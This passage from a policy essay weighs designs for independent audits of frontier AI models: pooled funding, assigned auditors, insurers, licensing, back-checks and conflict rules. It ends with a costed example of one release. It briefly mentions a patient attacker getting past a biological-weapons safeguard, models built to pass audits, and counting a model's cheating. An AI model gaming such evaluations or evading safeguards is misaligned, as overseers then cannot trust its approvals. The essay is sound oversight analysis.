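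Gujarat's trial supports the idea, since a central pool paid the honest auditors. The PCAOB shows that a compulsory levy can pay for oversight for two decades. Kalkar and colleagues also point to American drug regulation, where companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 but the agency decides. Their example of a voluntary fund is less encouraging, because the recipient still depends on the company to top it up. Meta set up the trust with $130 million to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts.

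But the Gujarat trial didn't test a levy, and it didn't test a pool on its own. With a single fund, a government that disliked the evaluators' findings could also put pressure on all of them at once by cutting the fund's budget, much as the SEC can cut the PCAOB's.

Companies could set up a fund without waiting for a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run one, partly because competitors who pool their money can face antitrust problems. But if companies can stop contributing, they keep some of the power that the fund was supposed to remove.

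All four contributors to the Kalkar paper belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would benefit most from a compulsory fund. The contributors acknowledge gaps in their plan and say that several of the bodies it relies on don't exist yet.

### Assigning the auditor

Assigning auditors, instead of letting the audited party choose them, has better evidence than most of the other safeguards. It was part of the package that made the same Gujarat audit firms more honest, and Italian towns' finances improved after a lottery replaced the mayor's choice of auditor.

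A pure lottery would work badly for AI because an evaluator that knows biology may know little about cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators bid for each job with a written testing plan. A committee would reject inadequate plans, compare the prices of the rest, and rotate the work when several bidders qualified. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't choose its own. This is more flexible than a lottery, but it gives the committee discretion that companies and evaluators will both try to influence.

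Rotation also has drawbacks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Each one also becomes another organisation holding the developer's secrets. One compromise would be to assign an auditor to a company for about three years and then bar the auditor from reappointment. The Italian evidence suggests that this ban matters.

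An assigned auditor still needs the company's cooperation. Under the Kalkar plan, the evaluator would write down in advance what information it needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. An evaluator that didn't get enough could report "insufficient evidence" as its finding. If a company needed approval to release a model, that finding would block the release, so the company would have a strong reason to provide the information.

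### Payment by insurers

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to want accurate audits, which is why Brundage and colleagues find the idea promising. None of the five older cases tests it. The closest comparison is credit ratings paid for by investors, which were not consistently more accurate than those paid for by issuers.

Even an insurer that bears the losses may not want to pay for audits. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models an insurer that covers firms whose staff may be unable to do the work if their AI fails. The insurer can't tell the capable firms from the others, so it charges the capable ones extra. A more accurate audit would reduce both that extra charge and the insurer's profit. Acting alone, the insurer pays for no auditing. The model concerns a different kind of certificate, and real insurers may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume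 that insurers will demand good audits.

A developer could also shop for an undemanding insurer. An insurer's losses are capped at the limit of its policy, so if a company has $100 million of cover and its model causes a $10 billion disaster, the insurer pays 1% of the cost. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits ordinary accidents with AI products better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

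### Licensing and inspecting auditors

The PCAOB's record supports inspection, since auditors it could inspect became tougher on their clients. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI auditors. It would accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw credentials, and it could pay higher salaries than a government agency. They suggest that several governments share the power to appoint its board, to make the body harder for any one government to capture. They also suggest that inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which goes further than reading the first auditor's file.

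Under the Kalkar plan, inspectors would check some evaluations at random, some because the stakes were high, and some after credible complaints. The results would affect which evaluators got work, so an evaluator would need to satisfy the inspector rather than the client.

Several states have started with licensing. California's SB 813, the bill on private verifiers that had stalled in committee, became law in September 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues. It lets organisations apply to a state agency to become official verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois went further in July with a law that, from 2028, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law doesn't specify who decides whether they are. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would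 require an assessment every six months by federally licensed verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues compare eight state and federal measures and mention no scheme for assigning auditors in any of them.

Licensing on its own has a poor record. The FCA found sloppy approvers after the gateway opened, and BF Borgers doubled in size while failing its inspections. An AI inspector would need the power to immediately stop a failing auditor from taking new clients, as Canada's did. Licensing can also shut out small research groups that can't manage the paperwork. Still, it helps honest firms. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from competitors who don't.

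### Repeating the audit

Back-checks are especially useful for AI because they can expose a bad approval before anyone gets hurt. The developer would keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, and a second team would get the same access without seeing the first team's report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether a company's staff understand research done by AI, recommends that auditors grade separately before they compare results, and that would suit back-checks too. The Kalkar plan would keep part of the fund in reserve for back-checks, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

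Sampling is difficult because there are so few releases. *Comprehension Audits* calculates that if 10% of cases are bad, auditors must look at 22 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months, so six companies might release 36 models a year. Suppose auditors wrongly approved four of them. A second team that repeated seven audits, about the same share as in Gujarat, would have only a 60% chance of picking at least one of the four. It would need to repeat 16 for a 90% chance, and it might still miss the fault in a model it checked.

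The other difficulty is measurement. Gujarat's second team put the same instruments in the same chimneys, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree in good faith, for instance about how to count its cheating. A second team checking an AI auditor should therefore begin with questions that have clear answers, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, whether the version on sale is the version the auditor tested, and whether a safeguard stops a fixed list of attacks.

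### Limits on auditors' other ties

Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI auditor paid equally by the six companies in the accord, and by nobody else, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of work. With a central fund, the limit would matter much less, because no client would control the fee.

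Shares and advisory work are easier to restrict. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs, because many experts in the field own stock from a previous job and can't easily sell it. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. There is little evidence from accounting to support such a ban, but an AI auditor that had helped design a safeguard would be judging its own work, a risk that Desai also raises.

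Cooling-off periods would make auditors wait before joining a company they had audited, and make company employees wait before auditing their former employer. So few people are qualified that a long wait could leave nobody to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent company employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, but admit that a lead auditor could then become a front for them. A waiting period also can't prevent auditors and developers from thinking alike. The Kalkar paper cites an analysis by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, which found that evaluators and lab staff share social circles and ideas about risk.

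These rules are all worth having because they are cheap. But a company that can replace its auditor can still put pressure on it, even if the auditor owns no shares in the company and sells it no advice.

### Publishing refusals and changes of auditor

An AI company could publish the name of every auditor it approached about a release, including any whose report it didn't use, and explain every change of auditor. The auditor would separately tell a regulator about each refusal. Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings supports this, and the lack of such a rule is a clear gap in the UK gateway. The rule needs no fund, and the six signatories of the accord could adopt the publishing part in January without a new law.

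Some secrecy would still be necessary, because the reason for a refusal might help an attacker. The company could announce the refusal immediately and publish the details after fixing the problem.

Lawsuits are a harder problem. An auditor might hesitate to refuse approval if the company could blame it for a fall in the share price and sue. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe AI models already risk legal threats or losing access, and that some have called for a legal safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow one but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for harm. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a draft federal bill that would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage honest refusals but also remove much of the penalty for careless approvals.

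### What makes AI harder to sign off

An auditor can measure whether a factory's waste water exceeds the legal limit, but frontier models have no agreed pass mark. The audit methods are also immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together. More than 66% of these audits were only concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor.

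Kalkar and colleagues would start with requirements that evaluators can already measure and add others as methods improve. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method existed. This is sensible, but early approvals would be narrow, and the public might not notice. Anthropic has suggested one possible threshold in a draft bill it circulated in Congress. According to the Kalkar paper, under the bill the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold is relatively clear, but nearly all everyday harm from AI would fall below it.

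Models also change after approval. A developer can relax a filter or connect a model to new tools without releasing a new version, and either change could make the approval misleading. Brundage and colleagues want approvals to lapse when something important changes, but nobody has agreed on which changes are important enough. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by listing in each approval the changes that would cancel it.

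Harm from an AI model may take a long time to appear, as it did with credit ratings, or people may never trace it to the model. Fines and lawsuits after an accident will therefore probably do less to keep AI auditors careful than checks on their work during the audit.

There are also too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that if the law requires more audits than the field can do well, auditors may produce poor ones. They suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work, which would also bring in people who have never worked for an AI company.

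### The case for a government decision

A government agency has no client to lose. It can demand information by law and use classified knowledge. And if the public will suffer the harm from a disaster, there is a good argument that someone accountable to the public should decide whether to take the risk.

Defenders of private audits reply that governments can't match the industry's salaries and struggle to keep experts. The FAA's record supports both sides. It left too much of the approval work to Boeing's staff, but its managers also overruled their own engineers, so a public approver can give in to pressure too. An AI agency could face political pressure because the government also buys AI models.

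Separating evaluation from the release decision avoids some of these problems. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators' findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", leaving the decision to a regulator or a court. The evaluator then never has to say no to a client, though a company could still press it to soften its findings. The regulator would need to do some testing itself, or, like the FAA, it would lose the knowledge it needs to refuse approval.

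### The case against any gate

The simplest objection to a compulsory sign-off is delay. If a lab releases a model every two months, a four-week audit takes up half the interval, and any dispute over the findings could add to that. Meanwhile, people go without a product that may be safer than the one it replaces. American voters seem willing to accept some delay. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

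A required sign-off could also protect the biggest companies from competition. An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is a small expense for Google and a serious one for a start-up. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small firms might give up on launching a product, and Desai also warns against a process too expensive for smaller developers. Scaling fees to company size and exempting models well behind the frontier would help, but neither would make up for the time a small team spends preparing for an audit.

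False reassurance worries even people who support audits. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and safety washing among the limits of audits, and the danger that developers will build models to pass them. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen describes the risk that laws will produce box-ticking and make everyone think the problem is under control. Blackmore's investors, who had approved documents in front of them, were falsely reassured in the same way. A release gate could also draw attention away from models that a company uses only internally.

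A compulsory sign-off would also put more pressure on auditors. METR can criticise Anthropic partly because METR's report doesn't stop a release. If it could, each week of delay might cost Anthropic far more than the audit, giving the company a much stronger reason to look for an easier auditor. Rules that relied on credit ratings had a similar effect. Compulsory sign-off from an auditor the company chooses could therefore be worse than the current voluntary tests, which at least aren't presented as approvals.

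### One release under two designs

This example uses invented figures to compare a client-pays sign-off with a pooled one. A developer wants to release a model on 1 March. An auditor finds that a patient attacker can get past the safeguard meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons.

In the client-pays design, the developer chooses the auditor and pays it $500,000 per release. The developer calls the attack unrealistic and asks the auditor to consider only what an ordinary user could do in one conversation. The auditor agrees and signs a report that is true within that scope. The model goes on sale on 1 March with an approval that customers assume covers biological weapons. If the auditor had refused, the developer could have hired another without anyone outside knowing.

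In the pooled design, a fund pays the same $500,000 and an administrator assigns the auditor. The auditor files its list of planned attacks before testing starts, so the developer can't narrow the scope afterwards. The auditor reports the weakness to the developer and the oversight body on the same day. The developer repairs the safeguard, the auditor retests it, and the model goes on sale on 15 March. A second team then picks this release for a back-check. The safeguard holds, but the team finds that the developer has since relaxed a filter, so the approval lapses until the developer restores the filter. For an open-weight model, the second team would have to finish before release, because the developer couldn't take the model back.

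The auditor's incentives explain much of the difference. Suppose it expects twelve more jobs from this developer, worth $6 million. If it refuses to sign off, it has a 50% chance of losing those jobs and the current fee. Being caught with a wrong approval would cost it $20 million, and the chance of being caught is 5% without back-checks. If a second team repeats a third of all audits and spots 60% of the faults it looks for, that chance rises to 24%.

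The auditor can also save $200,000 by doing a quick audit, which misses any serious fault. One model in ten has such a fault, so the expected penalty for a quick audit is a tenth of the expected cost of passing a bad model.

| Design | Expected cost of refusing a bad model | Expected cost of passing it | Saving from a quick audit | Expected penalty for a quick audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $3.25 million | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
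| Fund pays and administrator assigns, no back-checks | $0 | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Fund pays and administrator assigns, with back-checks | $0 | $4.8 million | $200,000 | $480,000 |

In the client-pays design, the auditor gains more by passing a bad model than by refusing it. Assignment and pooled payment fix that, but the auditor still gains by doing a quick job and never finding the fault. The version of the reform that Gujarat kept has this weakness. Only the design with back-checks gives the auditor an incentive both to look properly and to refuse a bad model.

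With 36 releases a year, the fund would spend $18 million on audits and $6 million on back-checks, or about $4 million for each of six companies, plus administration. Each model would also reach customers two weeks later. The result depends on how well the second team finds faults. If it spotted only one in ten of the faults it looked for, the auditor's chance of being caught would fall to about 8%, and a quick audit would again be profitable for the auditor.
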